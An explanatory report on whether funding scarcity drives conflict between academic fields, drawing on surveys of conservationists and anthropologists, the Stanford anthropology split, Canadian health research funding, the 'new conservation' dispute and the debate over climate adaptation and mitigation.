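
According to a University of Cambridge summary, about 49 percent of respondents thought it wrong to displace people for protected areas, and 57 percent thought strict protected areas were necessary. Only 52 percent thought conservation should work with capitalism, but 84 percent thought corporations could be a positive force. Many respondents evidently held views from opposite sides of the published debate.

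Respondents trained in biology were more supportive of science-led ecocentrism than those trained in the social sciences. The paper states that social scientists "strongly oppose" it, but "less enthusiastic" is probably more accurate, because the analysis compares groups with each other and hardly anyone in the sample opposed it outright.

The result is good evidence against a split into two opposing camps, but the survey had limits. The researchers distributed it through mailing lists and social media, so respondents selected themselves, and highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries were over-represented. Respondents also saw the statements without context and did not have to make trade-offs. Someone could favour both strict reserves and the rights of local people, but might have to choose between them if a government proposed a reserve where people live.

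The survey could also detect only divisions its statements covered. *International disparities in conservation priorities are more complicated than Global North–Global South divisions* (2025) describes an enduring disagreement over whether to prioritize individual wild animals or groups of animals, which isn't one of the three dimensions.

A field that isn't divided into camps can still have a hostile dispute. A few people can run a campaign, and they may have more influence over money and posts than thousands of moderate colleagues. Sandbrook and colleagues found that very senior conservationists were less supportive of science-led ecocentrism than junior ones, while more senior respondents were more supportive of conservation through capitalism. The average respondent's opinion may therefore be a poor guide to what happens on a committee.

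### American anthropologists and "science"

American anthropology has a similar reputation for internal conflict. Its four traditional subfields are archaeology and biological, cultural and linguistic anthropology. In 2010 the American Anthropological Association proposed removing the word "science" from its long-term plan, and journalists described a discipline split between supporters and enemies of science.

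Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2019), in *Anthropology’s Science Wars*, tested that description by emailing 1,553 professors in American doctoral programmes. They received 301 usable replies, a response rate of 19 percent. Some of the statements concerned Napoleon Chagnon, who had linked violence to reproductive success among Yanomami men in the Amazon and whose critics accused him of unethical fieldwork. The table shows the percentage who agreed with a few of the 38 statements. (It omits the linguistic anthropologists, of whom only nine replied, as a separate group.)

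| Statement | All | Archaeology | Biological | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science has improved human well-being | 89 | 93 | 93 | 85 |
| Science is just one way of knowing, no more valid than others | 22 | 22 | 8 | 29 |
| Antiscientific attitudes undermine anthropology | 54 | 60 | 85 | 31 |
| Evolutionary biology helps to explain human cultures | 57 | 61 | 77 | 41 |
| Chagnon harmed the Yanomami through unethical fieldwork | 41 | 39 | 17 | 58 |
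| Chagnon's research on violence and reproduction is credible | 38 | 38 | 64 | 26 |

Very few anthropologists in any subfield were against science in general. Only 13 percent of the whole sample, and 20 percent of cultural anthropologists, thought that removing "science" from the plan was a worthy effort. But 85 percent of biological anthropologists believed that antiscientific attitudes were undermining the discipline. The survey can't show whether they overestimated their opponents' numbers or a minority in influential positions did the damage.

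Respondents disagreed much more sharply on specific questions, most of all about Chagnon. The disagreement also followed gender and political lines. Thirty-six percent of women but only 12 percent of men agreed that science is just one way of knowing. Among political moderates, 55 percent found Chagnon's research credible, compared with 15 percent of self-described radicals.

Horowitz and colleagues found significant differences between women and men on 21 statements, and between biological anthropologists and other anthropologists on 16. Their statistical model compared each subfield with the nine linguistic anthropologists, a group so small that real differences are hard to detect, so these counts don't show that gender matters more than subfield. For political views, the comparison group was only five conservatives and libertarians.

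The survey by Horowitz and colleagues compared group averages and, unlike the conservation survey, did not test whether individuals formed clusters. People with strong feelings about the dispute may have been more likely to reply, which would make the discipline look more divided than it is. None of the statements was about money, so the survey can't link any of these divisions to a shortage of it.

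### The split and reunion at Stanford

Disagreement among anthropologists at Stanford University led the university to split its anthropology department into two in 1998, one for anthropological sciences and one for cultural and social anthropology.

According to Stanford Magazine's *Divided They Stand* (2000), the old department had been fairly tranquil for most of its 42 years. Scarce funding had at first restricted it to cultural and social anthropology. The trouble began in 1985, when the dean, Norman Wessells, proposed expanding it by hiring two people for a new programme on human origins. The chairman at the time expected a visible programme to attract more money for other areas, but some cultural anthropologists saw the proposal as an attempt to change the balance between subfields.

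Two committees of outside anthropologists recommended hiring people who could bridge the divide, but the recommendation only caused more friction. Two searches for new staff failed because the department's members couldn't agree on what the posts were for. In 1996 the provost asked a law professor to run the department temporarily. The following year, a new dean refused tenure to Akhil Gupta, a cultural anthropologist whom the senior faculty had endorsed. Gupta's supporters accused the administration of bias, which the dean denied, and Gupta won on appeal. A few months later, a majority of the department voted to separate.

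The magazine's account mentions no budget cut before the conflict. Money per researcher could have fallen unreported, but the immediate dispute was over new posts. The department's members went without new colleagues because they disagreed about which kind to hire, a little like Tajfel's schoolboys, who gave up points to keep the other group from getting ahead.

The university divided the resources equitably, and each new department had its own students and degrees. This removed most reasons to fight, but nearly two years later Gupta said "there are no relations" between the two groups. Two cultural anthropologists joined anthropological sciences, so the split didn't follow the subfields exactly. Stanford Magazine suggests that personal conflicts and old disappointments mattered as much as philosophy.

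In January 2007 the university's leaders decided to reunite the departments. Stanford Magazine's *Together Again* (2007) reports that professors could stay where they were, but those who did would get no funding for future graduate students. Both chairs said the decision surprised them. One of them, John Rick, told Inside Higher Ed that it was "entirely top-down" and that he saw few advantages. The dean gave academic reasons: the departments' expertise overlapped, students would have more choice, and recent departures made it a good time to plan new appointments together.

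The merged department opened that September. A month later, some professors were still complaining about how the university had handled the merger, according to a student newspaper report quoted in Savage Minds' *Rewrapping the Sacred Bundle* (2007). After the first year, the new chair, James Ferguson, wrote in the Stanford Department of Anthropology's *Anthropology Newsletter Volume 1* that the department had met all its challenges, though a chair would be unlikely to say otherwise in the department's own newsletter.

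The hostility may have ended because many of the original opponents had left, rather than because of the nine years apart or the threat to graduate funding. Rick, one of the few remaining tenured anthropologists who had been there for the split, said that he and Ferguson already got along.

Other universities tried less drastic arrangements. Harvard divided its department into semi-autonomous wings. Emory put biological and cultural anthropologists in alternating offices, required seminars that spanned both subfields, and balanced hiring between the two. A former chair at Emory described these measures as a way to counter separatism. Nobody appears to have compared their effects with those of Stanford's approach.

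### Canadian health researchers and the newcomers

A reform in Canada shows how scientists can respect a neighbouring field but refuse to share money with it. In 2000 the government replaced its Medical Research Council with the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), whose wider mandate included the social causes of ill health. This allowed social scientists to seek a larger place in a field that laboratory and clinical researchers had long dominated.

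Albert, Laberge and colleagues (2008) found in *Biomedical scientists' perception of the social sciences in health research* that biomedical scientists were often unreceptive to the social sciences. Those with the most negative views held that social science could not produce valid and reliable results because it didn't lend itself to experiments.

The same team also interviewed 94 members of the CIHR's peer review committees by telephone: 31 biomedical scientists, 30 clinician scientists (whose work combines research with medical practice) and 33 social scientists. The researchers scored each person's view of social science from 1 to 5. Of the biomedical scientists, 8 were receptive, 7 ambivalent and 16 unreceptive. Of the clinician scientists, 12 were receptive, 11 ambivalent and 7 unreceptive.

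Receptive scientists said the right method depends on the question, and some pointed out that laboratory work also involves interpretation. Unreceptive ones ranked experiments highest and qualitative research, such as interview studies, lowest. The social scientists all thought well of their own field but spent much of their time criticising experimental scientists for overlooking their own biases. This is roughly what Bourdieu's theory predicts, since each group defended standards that suited its own work.

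The interviewers then asked whether social science should get a catch-up budget or more review committees. Most of the biomedical and clinician scientists said no without hesitation, including 17 of the 20 who were receptive to social science. Their main reasons were that Canada already had a separate council for the social sciences and humanities, that their own fields were short of money, and that the CIHR should award grants on merit, which they judged by the standards of experimental science.

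These answers are the most direct evidence in this group of studies that money affects relations between fields. They also suggest that scientists with a friendlier opinion of a neighbouring field may still not support its budget. But someone who opposes a special budget may want to protect her own field without wishing the other harm, and the existence of a second council was a reasonable objection. The "receptive" category was also broad enough to include a clinician scientist who described the proposal as taking money from superior science and giving it to inferior science.

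The scientists' belief that their fields were underfunded is evidence only of perceived scarcity. The team didn't compare their answers with answers from a period when funding was more plentiful, or check how the scientists voted on committees. A scientist who opposed a catch-up budget in a telephone interview might still have scored a good sociology proposal fairly.

The researchers suspected that biomedical scientists would give polite answers to a social scientist, so they included a physician among the three interviewers, but this made no difference to the answers.

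### A dormant boundary becomes active

In *Action in the Space Between*, Mäkinen (2018) studied the break-up of an anthropology department at an elite American research university. She leaves the department unnamed to protect the people she interviewed. She asked why the disagreement between humanistic and evolutionary approaches, which is as old as the discipline, suddenly became unbearable.

Before the conflict, social and cultural anthropologists outnumbered biological anthropologists two to one. One biological anthropologist described the atmosphere as "live and let live". The biological anthropologists resented having few graduate students and little say in decisions, but they were too few to expect equality, so they didn't press for it. Mäkinen calls a boundary like this "latent", because people know it exists but don't organise their relations around it.

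The university administration then strengthened biological anthropology with new appointments. This made the two groups more equal in size and allowed the minority to compete for posts and students. It also made other differences coincide with the intellectual one. All of the biological anthropologists were now tenured men, while half of the social and cultural anthropologists were recently hired women. Organisational researchers call such a division a faultline and expect it to be stronger when several differences overlap. Disagreements are easier to contain when each side is mixed in age, sex and job security.

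Once the boundary became active, people attacked one another personally as well as professionally. One man said colleagues had called him a racist and a Nazi because his work combined biology and psychology. Another interviewee said social and cultural anthropologists had blocked an offer to hire several biological anthropologists or archaeologists. Eventually nobody would serve as chair, and the administration let the department vote on whether to split.

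Some members did not join in. They put the running of the department first and supported appointing people from the other side. One met privately with opponents on neutral ground and described these conversations as the hardest of his life.

Money played a part in the conflict, even though Mäkinen describes no cut and the decisive change brought additional posts. The minority's complaint was partly about resources, and one member said that after the split he had graduate students and a nicer office. A simple scarcity theory would not predict a conflict when posts are being added, but the contest model may explain it. A group with no chance of winning has little reason to put effort into a fight, and the new appointments gave the minority a chance while threatening the majority's control. By this reasoning, growth can start a conflict if it goes to one side and changes who is likely to win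 the next vote.

The evidence for this sequence is limited. Mäkinen interviewed 17 people some years after the split, and another 17 refused, some because the memories were painful or they feared for their careers. Only six of those interviewed had lived through the split itself. Interviewees also disagreed about its origin. One social and cultural anthropologist said that colleagues had persuaded the deans to act, while a biological anthropologist said that the deans had imposed the appointments. One former member blamed personalities, saying that the people who had caused trouble in the old department went on to do the same in the new one.

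### What researchers say about competing for grants

*The culture of scientific research* (Joynson, Leyser and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2014 British survey with 970 responses. About 94 percent of respondents thought that applying for funding was very competitive. The most common answer to a question about what was doing the most harm to research in the UK was a lack of funding, named by 31 percent.

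Respondents said that competition could bring out the best in people, but also that it led to less collaboration and poorer research practices. Yet when asked what was doing the most good, they most often named increased collaboration, which some thought was reducing competition between teams. Both could be true, because scientists may collaborate more within a consortium while becoming more guarded towards rivals outside it.

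The survey's respondents selected themselves, and many worked in bioscience or medicine. Joynson and colleagues tried to check the complaints about funding trends against funders' figures, but most funders had no detailed figures readily available. The complaints are therefore evidence of perceived scarcity. They also concern competition in general, so they are little evidence of whether respondents direct their frustration at a neighbouring field.

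*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (2024), by Stephanie Meirmans, compares researchers in the Netherlands, where 20 to 30 percent of grant applications succeeded, with researchers in Switzerland, where 50 to 60 percent did. Meirmans held twelve group sessions in 2018 and analysed eleven, with 53 participants from the natural sciences, medicine and the humanities. Participants typed their comments anonymously, which made it easier to be frank in front of colleagues.

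Of the 317 comments, 61 were about peer review. Only Swiss participants said that competition directed money to the best research. Dutch participants were more likely to complain that panels favoured their members' own interests, and some senior researchers thought that peer review no longer worked at all.

Humanities scholars in both countries complained of bias between schools or fields. Even in Switzerland, where most applications succeed, one asked how to prevent a situation in which "competition between projects turns into competition between disciplines". The Dutch funder had put the humanities and social sciences into one programme, and several humanities scholars there thought this reduced their chances. One reported that board members from the social sciences rejected research that wasn't empirical, which excluded large parts of the humanities.

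Another 29 comments concerned collaboration. Many participants welcomed it in principle, but some felt that funders forced them into partnerships with little benefit. A senior Swiss humanities scholar said that such partnerships often existed only on paper. A funder that treats joint applications as a sign of good relations between fields could easily be wrong.

The comparison between the countries can't isolate the effect of scarcity, because Dutch policy also steers research more strongly and Meirmans recruited participants partly through personal networks. She had expected more complaints about pressure to publish from researchers in the Netherlands, but nearly all of them came from junior researchers in Switzerland.

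The Dutch complaint about the combined programme could have at least two causes. Humanities scholars may have resented neighbouring fields because the success rate was low, or they may have objected to judges who didn't recognise their kind of work, which could happen at any success rate. A funder could help distinguish these causes by giving the humanities their own board while keeping success rates the same, then asking the same researchers again.

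## Conservation biology and its internal disputes

A survey of 9,264 conservationists found no split into two camps, but a few of the field's best-known scientists had spent the previous years attacking each other in public over "new conservation". About thirty years earlier, conservation biology was the newcomer alongside wildlife management, forestry and fisheries biology, which already had agencies, budgets and jobs. The boundary with those older fields seems to have caused much less conflict.

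### A new field beside wildlife management

In 1978 a group of academic scientists, zookeepers and wildlife conservationists held a banquet at the San Diego Wild Animal Park. According to the textbook chapter *The History and Distinctions of Conservation Biology*, the new approach found its direction at this meeting. The Society for Conservation Biology followed in 1985, and more than 200 people came to its first annual meeting in Montana in June 1987, according to a history on the website Kottu.

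The American biologist Michael Soulé did the most to define the field. Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, wrote that it is related to ecology roughly as surgery is to physiology. He called it a "crisis discipline" because its practitioners often have to act before they know all the facts. In western New Guinea, for example, logging and resettlement were moving so fast that Indonesia fixed the boundaries of new national parks in 1981, even though no biologist had ever visited two of the largest areas recommended. Soulé also built ethics into the definition. One of his postulates was that the diversity of organisms is good, which he admitted nobody could test or prove.

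Soulé distinguished conservation biology from the older "resource" fields in two ways. Those fields mainly had economic aims, so most of their management money had to go to commercial and recreational uses. They also concentrated on a few valuable species, such as deer, waterfowl and timber trees, and neglected nearly all others. But Soulé immediately qualified both distinctions. He wrote that individual wildlife biologists valued nature for its own sake, that some resource agencies were becoming more "ecological", and that the new field could complement the older ones by supplying theory.

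In Abbott's terms, Soulé was claiming work that established professions had left undone. Few wildlife managers would have lost anything if somebody else studied orchids or beetles, which probably made the claim easier to accept.

One response to conservation biology was that its ideas were not new. *Conservation Biology and the Evolution of a Land Ethic* argues that Aldo Leopold, a founder of wildlife management, had already proposed most of what conservation biologists now endorsed, and that two of his students had practised it in their work on harriers and prairie chickens. The name was already in use by 1937, when a government notice, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service keeps online, listed "professional solidarity" among "conservation biologists" as an aim of the newly founded Wildlife Society. Wildlife managers were the unwelcome newcomers at that time. In a letter of May 1936,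 the ecologist Walter Taylor asked Leopold whether they could form a section of an existing society, such as the Ecological Society of America, instead of dividing biologists still further.

In its conservation policies, The Wildlife Society (1992) named ecology as its main scientific discipline and claimed an interest in "all organisms", which covers everything Soulé thought wildlife managers had neglected. The wording may not have been a reply to him, since a society could easily have used such broad language before his field existed.

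Wildlife management, the older field, also had more secure funding than conservation biology. Federal taxes on guns and ammunition pay for much of American wildlife management under the Pittman-Robertson Act of 1937, and a similar tax on fishing tackle supports fisheries. In a 1989 newsletter, The Wildlife Society reported that President Bush had promised to remove spending caps from both funds and that the Senate had approved a budget without them. The Society was also asking Congress for an extra $37.1 million for waterfowl projects, and for money for work on endangered species and biological diversity, which were conservation biology's own subjects. Wildlife biologists may have seen conservation biologists as allies or may have hoped to do that work themselves.

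University posts let people belong to both fields. Stanley Temple, a wildlife ecologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, helped create a graduate programme there in conservation biology and sustainable development, according to UW–Madison CALS's *Conservator of biological diversity* (1997). Meffe (1997), who worked in a wildlife department in Florida, wrote in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity* that the new field had influenced the management of biodiversity far more than its age would suggest. The fields kept separate national societies, even though their aims overlapped broadly, as *Wildlife conservation and restoration ecology* points out.

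Two of the four case questions have only partial answers here. The lifting of the caps suggests that wildlife money was growing in 1989, but we can't tell from it how much money either field had per researcher. The documents contain plenty of boundary work but no hostile acts, meaning attempts to take away the other side's grants, posts or journals. Policy statements and university announcements are usually polite, however, so a fight in a hiring committee would not appear in them. Since no hostile acts are recorded, there are none that funding could explain. The two fields ended up with overlapping membership, and one plausible reason is that the law reserved the older field's main income for its own purposes.

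### The case for new conservation

The later dispute was mainly about the Nature Conservancy, the largest and richest environmental organisation in the world. It had traditionally bought land with the help of wealthy donors and kept developers off it. The ecologist Peter Kareiva became its chief scientist in 2002.

Kareiva had once worked firmly within the older tradition. In the early 1990s he testified in a Seattle court for environmentalists who wanted to protect the spotted owl from logging. Loggers sat at the back with their children on their laps and held signs that read "You care more about owls than my children." The sight stayed with him, according to *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, Winter 2015).

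*Conservation in the Anthropocene* (Kareiva, Marvier and Lalasz, 2012) argued that parks alone had failed. The number of protected areas grew from under 10,000 in 1950 to over 100,000 in 2009, yet species kept declining. Parks had also driven an estimated five million to tens of millions of people off their land over the past century. In 1982 the Ugandan government violently expelled thousands of people to make a park at Mburo. When a new government let them return four years later, they slaughtered the wildlife and vandalised the park's buildings.

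The three also thought that ecologists had exaggerated how fragile nature is. They cited a review of 240 studies of ecosystems after disturbances such as deforestation, mining and oil spills. In 173 of the studies, or 72 percent, species abundance and other measures recovered at least partly. If much of nature can survive in farmed, logged and urban landscapes, they argued, conservationists should work there too, and with the corporations that shape those landscapes. They argued that conservationists should also favour projects that help the most people, especially the poor, because people who gain from a forest have a reason to defend it.

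Kareiva and colleagues said they didn't want to abolish reserves, but they did want to stop pursuing biodiversity "for biodiversity's sake", and this angered their critics most. In BioScience, Kareiva and Marvier (2012) made the case more mildly, calling for strategies that maximise biodiversity and human well-being together. This version is easier to defend, but it leaves open what to do when the two conflict.

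### The case against it

The reply that attracted the most attention was Soulé's editorial *The "New Conservation"* (2013). He found no evidence that people become kinder to nature as they get richer. Richer people consume more, and rich countries often protect their own forests at the expense of forests elsewhere. He also doubted that landscapes designed for human benefit would have room for lions, elephants or crocodiles, which help keep whole ecosystems stable. A longer paper, *The "New Conservation's" Surrender to Development* (Miller, Soulé and Terborgh, 2013), added that losing species makes ecosystems less productive and less resilient, and raises the risk of catastrophic disease.

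In *What is the future of conservation?* (2014), Doak, Bakker and colleagues made what is probably the strongest case against Kareiva and his allies. They pointed out that conservation had always served people. Only 17 percent of the American federal land with some conservation role was designated wilderness, and agencies ran most of the rest largely for human use. Several studies also suggested that species losses would have been far greater without parks, so continuing losses did not show that parks had failed. Their main objection was that Kareiva and his allies had presented a moral choice as a scientific finding. No data can settle whether human welfare matters more than the survival of the desert tortoise, and Doak and colleagues acknowledged that their own position was also a statement of values.

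Greenwald, Dellasala and Terborgh (2013), in *Nothing New in Kareiva and Marvier*, accused Kareiva and Marvier of misrepresenting Soulé's 1985 essay as inattentive to people. The essay supports this accusation, because Soulé wrote that advice on parks should consider indigenous peoples and the local economy.

Neither side was right about every fact. The 72 percent figure counts partial recoveries, and recovery after an oil spill does not bring back an extinct species. But the evictions did happen, and Doak and colleagues partly conceded the point when they answered that conservationists had been trying for three decades to do better.

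### Attacks on standing

Soulé went beyond criticizing new conservation and wrote that it "does not deserve to be labeled conservation". In 2013 he, the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson and others wrote to the Nature Conservancy's president to complain about Kareiva, whose views they called "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". In a journal article a year later, Stuart Pimm, an ecologist at Duke University, likened Kareiva to a prostitute serving industry. The letter to Kareiva's employer is the clearest hostile act in the dispute, although it is uncertain whether the signers wanted him dismissed or only restrained.

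Kareiva's side attacked its opponents' standing as scientists. He and his co-authors wrote that conservationists' ideas of wilderness had "never been supported by good conservation science" and compared parks to Disneyland. When a listener at one event objected that his view wasn't the consensus among ecologists, Kareiva cheerfully agreed and told her to wait two years, according to Greenwire's *Myth-busting scientist pushes greens past reliance on ‘horror stories’* (2012).

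He also told Issues in Science and Technology that reviewers "hammered" papers with good news about nature. His example was a paper from twenty years earlier that contradicted the common belief that certain warblers were declining. He said reviewers had harshly criticized it because they feared it would weaken the campaign against tropical deforestation. This is one participant's recollection, but if it is accurate, some of the field's gatekeeping predates the dispute over new conservation.

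Gieryn would see both tactics as attempts at expulsion. Soulé defined conservation by its goal, which excluded Kareiva, and Kareiva defined good conservation science by its evidence, which excluded many traditionalists.

### Where the donors' money went

Soulé asked whether new projects would take funds "skimmed from the dwindling conservation budgets" of charities and governments. He believed donors gave to the Nature Conservancy to protect wild creatures, and that spending their gifts on economic development would divert the money from that purpose. Doak and colleagues wondered why anyone should give to conservation groups that did this, since a donor who mainly wanted to help the poor could choose Oxfam. On the other side, Kareiva and colleagues blamed slow progress partly on wealthy supporters who clung to the old approach. Both camps apparently thought existing donors preferred traditional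 conservation, but they disagreed about whether an organisation should follow those donors or change their minds.

The best evidence on what donors did comes from the journalist Jeremy Hance (2016), in *How big donors and corporations shape conservation goals*.

| Funder | What changed | Effect on traditional conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Gave Conservation International $10 million in 2012 to monitor the environment and farming in four African countries | Probably no direct loss, since the foundation had rarely funded environmental work |
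| Moore Foundation | Announced $100 million for protected areas in the Amazon and Andes in 2016, and $90 million for sustainable food production | Still large sums, but no longer the only priority |
| Darwin Initiative (British government) | Shifted partly towards poverty relief from 2011, with some money moving to the aid ministry, which required benefits for local people | A real loss for species that live far from people |
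| Andrew Sabin Family Foundation | Moved from Conservation International to smaller groups such as the Rainforest Trust | A gain |

Some funding did shift, and the Darwin Initiative is the clearest case because an existing fund changed its rules. Paul Salaman, head of the Rainforest Trust, gave Hance another example. When Salaman approached the Moore Foundation in 2014, it said it would consider funding his group if the group worked on making cattle ranching more efficient. He refused because he thought more profitable ranches would lead to more forest clearing.

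It is less clear whether conservation as a whole was short of money. American charities for the environment and animals took in $10.5 billion in 2014, and their spending rose by 7 percent from the year before. These figures include zoos and animal rights groups, so wildlife groups may have done worse. Andrew Terry of the Durrell Wildlife Conservation Trust told Hance that groups like his were getting a shrinking share, but he, like Salaman, had an interest in saying so because he ran programmes that needed the money. Soulé's description of budgets as "dwindling" is therefore evidence of perceived scarcity, and the amount of money per researcher remains unknown.

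Values explain why people took the sides they did better than money does. Soulé had published his belief in the worth of diversity in 1985, and Kareiva's doubts went back to the Seattle courtroom, long before the Darwin Initiative changed its rules. Several of the angriest critics were eminent professors, who probably had little personal income at stake.

People who had long disagreed about values began to fight when one side looked likely to decide what a shared institution was for, as had happened in the anthropology departments. Soulé wrote that traditional conservationists had no wish to stop humanitarians from helping the poor, but he objected to humanitarian work done in conservation's name and with conservation's money. According to Hance, the Rainforest Trust's 2014 income of $4.6 million was less than half of 1 percent of the Nature Conservancy's, which means the Conservancy took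 in more than $920 million. A change of mission there could redirect more money than most grant programmes hand out.

### The call for inclusive conservation

On 6 November 2014, Heather Tallis and the marine ecologist Jane Lubchenco called in *Nature* for an end to the fighting, with 238 co-signatories (Tallis, 2014). They thought a healthy debate had turned into "vitriolic, personal battles" that were holding up progress and discouraging funders, though they gave no figures for lost funding. They also objected that a few people, nearly all of them men, dominated the debate. Tallis told ASU News that almost no women were heard in it, even though women held more than half of the leadership positions in American conservation organisations (*ASU scientists support call for inclusion in conservation*).

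The signatories proposed that conservationists accept every reason for protecting nature, from moral to economic, and use whichever suits the audience. A campaigner might talk about clean water to a city council and about the beauty of a forest to hikers. The signatories also wanted universities to teach the field's varied history, conferences and journals to include more people from under-represented groups, and researchers to test which methods work.

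The appeal's signatories included people from both sides, among them Michelle Marvier, Kareiva's co-author; Paul Ehrlich, who had taught Soulé; and James Estes, whose research on large predators Soulé had cited against new conservation. Soulé and Kareiva did not sign, nor did Wilson, Pimm, Terborgh or Doak. Tallis was lead scientist at the Nature Conservancy, and at least ten signatories listed it as an affiliation, so traditionalists had some reason to doubt that the appeal was neutral.

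One blogger complained in *Conserving nature and embracing each other* (2014) that, apart from a sentence on testing hypotheses, the article was about courtesy, not science. Chris Sandbrook made a more serious objection in *What is conservation?* (2015), that conservation was too varied to fit into one movement and that a show of unity might stifle debate over real differences. He preferred to let people with similar values name and promote their own kind of conservation, within a broader field he compared to "a parliament not a corporation". Separate groups could then choose their partners and get on with their work.

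The signatories' proposal works well for persuading the public, since a speaker can use several arguments at once, but it is less useful for dividing a budget. Two people who accept all the values of nature may still disagree over whether the next million dollars should be spent on buying forest or improving farms. Sandbrook's parliament would have the same problem, since it would also have to decide how to spend limited money.

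### After the letter

About a week after the letter appeared, Soulé and Kareiva spoke to 600 young ecologists at a conference in Tacoma. Both avoided the controversy. Soulé told the audience that "we all want the same thing" and admitted that scientists like him form an idea in their early twenties and never give it up. The letter probably didn't cause this restraint. Kareiva had replied to Soulé's editorial the same year in *New Conservation* (2014), where he praised Soulé for inspiring generations of students and offered to look for common ground.

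The argument continued in 2015, when Kareiva debated a new opponent, Clive Spash, at a congress in Montpellier. Spash, an ecological economist, also wanted conservation to benefit people but rejected working with business. Sandbrook and colleagues recall that part of the audience gave Spash a standing ovation, while others were horrified and didn't clap. The reaction prompted them to turn their small Q study into the global survey.

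Over the next few years, more people joined the debate, and it centered less on two men. Erle Ellis, in *Nature for the People*, told readers of the Breakthrough Institute, which had published the 2012 manifesto, to stop believing in any "single best way to value nature". From another direction, Büscher and Fletcher (2020), in *Conservation needs a revolution*, demanded radical change. Soulé died in June 2020, and Mountain Journal then republished his editorial as *Soulé's Last Warning*. Nobody had settled whom conservation is for. The personal attacks seem to have become rarer, but that impression is based on a handful of articles, not a count of hostile statements before and after 2014.

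By 2026 some conservationists were more worried about the environmental movement's focus on climate change. In May the founder of the Conservation Strategy Fund argued in The Atlantic's *How the Environmental Movement Lost Its Soul* (2026) that this focus had left the movement "unmoored from nature", and that the movement treated the climate as if it had nothing to do with wild places. His complaint was about attention and priorities, and it doesn't show that the old dispute had returned.

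It is unclear whether recent cuts in foreign aid, including the closure of the US Agency for International Development in 2025, revived or calmed the quarrel. The agency paid for conservation in many poorer countries, often in projects that also aimed to raise people's incomes. If the cuts fell mainly on people-centred conservation, its supporters may now be competing for the private donors on whom traditional groups depend. Sherif's theory would predict that such competition increases hostility. Comparing grant records from before and after 2025 with what each camp wrote about the other could show whether this happened.

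## Climate adaptation and mitigation

Climate policy has two main parts. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example by replacing a coal plant with a wind farm. Adaptation means limiting the damage from warming, for example with sea walls, drought-resistant crops or better flood warnings. Most researchers now say the world needs both, but in the 1990s many advocates of emission cuts distrusted any talk of adaptation, and people who worked on it complained that the subject was taboo.

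Both sides of the climate dispute wanted to protect people from harm. They disagreed mainly about whether discussing one remedy would weaken support for the other, which is easier to test than a difference in values such as Kareiva and Soulé's disagreement about the purpose of conservation.

### The taboo

In 1992 Al Gore, who became US vice-president the following year, called adaptation a kind of laziness and "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". In 1998 Michael Thompson and Steve Rayner wrote that advocates of emission cuts saw adaptation as the religious right saw sex education in schools, as a moral compromise that would encourage dangerous behaviour. Pielke, Prins and colleagues quoted both remarks in *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, published in *Nature* in 2007. They added that policy discussions in the 1980s had treated adaptation as an important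 option, so the distaste for it came later.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argued in *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005) that the 1992 UN climate convention also put adaptation at a disadvantage by counting only human-caused change as climate change. Under that definition, adaptation is a cost that countries could have avoided by cutting emissions. The definition also affected who got money, because the convention's funding rules favoured projects with global benefits, such as a wind farm in a poor country, over those with only local benefits, such as a sea wall.

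### The case for mitigation first

The journalist David Roberts wrote in Grist in 2006 that business-friendly groups on the American right were telling the public that warming would be mild, that deep emission cuts would do more harm, and that people could simply adapt. He warned that if this view won, countries would keep heating the planet and paying for new defences until they were exhausted and bankrupt. Roberts thought it would be crazy not to prepare for changes already inevitable, but he wanted the public to agree on stopping the warming first.

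There were at least two other good reasons to put mitigation first. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for a century or more, so a decade of delay does lasting harm, whereas a city can often build a sea wall ten years later than planned. Also, a country that builds a sea wall keeps most of the benefit, but it shares the benefit of its emission cuts with the whole world. Governments therefore already have a reason to neglect mitigation, and even a weak excuse may be enough for them to do so.

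Mitigation also makes adaptation easier. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) expected adaptation to be more likely to succeed if the climate changed more slowly. In *The Adaptation Conundrum*, the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt maintains that nobody will be able to adapt to an average warming of 3°C. That is a much stronger claim than the IPCC's, since some places could cope with far more warming than others.

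The arguments against adaptation were more persuasive when early emission cuts could still have prevented most of the warming. Scientific American's *Adapt or Mitigate?* concedes that opposing adaptation might have been reasonable in 1988, but argues that it no longer was three decades later because the cuts hadn't happened.

### The 2007 article and Gore's change of mind

Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons why the taboo on adaptation could not last. Emission cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate. People were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as rapid population growth on coasts. And developing countries, which expected to suffer most, had asked for more attention to adaptation in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

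"Lifting the taboo on adaptation" (2007) gave the example of flooding in the Philippines, where policymakers had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year. Meanwhile, groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres to more than a decimetre a year, at least ten times as fast. The paper also cited a study estimating that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 even without climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7 percent.

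These examples show that emission cuts are a poor way to protect people from some present dangers. They are weaker evidence about the long run, since sea-level rise can speed up and warming has many effects besides malaria. The article called for institutions and investment for adaptation at least equal to those that the UN convention and the Kyoto Protocol had created, but it didn't argue against mitigation.

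By 2008 Gore had changed his mind. He told *The Economist* that he "used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) welcomed this but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as funders treated it as a consequence of failing to mitigate.

The resources that adaptation and mitigation could take from each other depended on what was scarce. Adaptation could gain research grants, public money for poorer countries or political attention without gaining the other two.

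### Research money

The best-known estimate of climate research funding is from 2020, when Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool analysed 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received 770 percent more money for climate-related research than the social sciences. Only 0.12 percent of all research funding went to the social science of mitigation.

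On these figures, the largest funding gap was between disciplines. A sociologist who studied how households save energy was working on mitigation, but probably had as much trouble finding a grant as one who studied flood warnings, a form of adaptation. Engineers and climate modellers probably found funding more easily than either.

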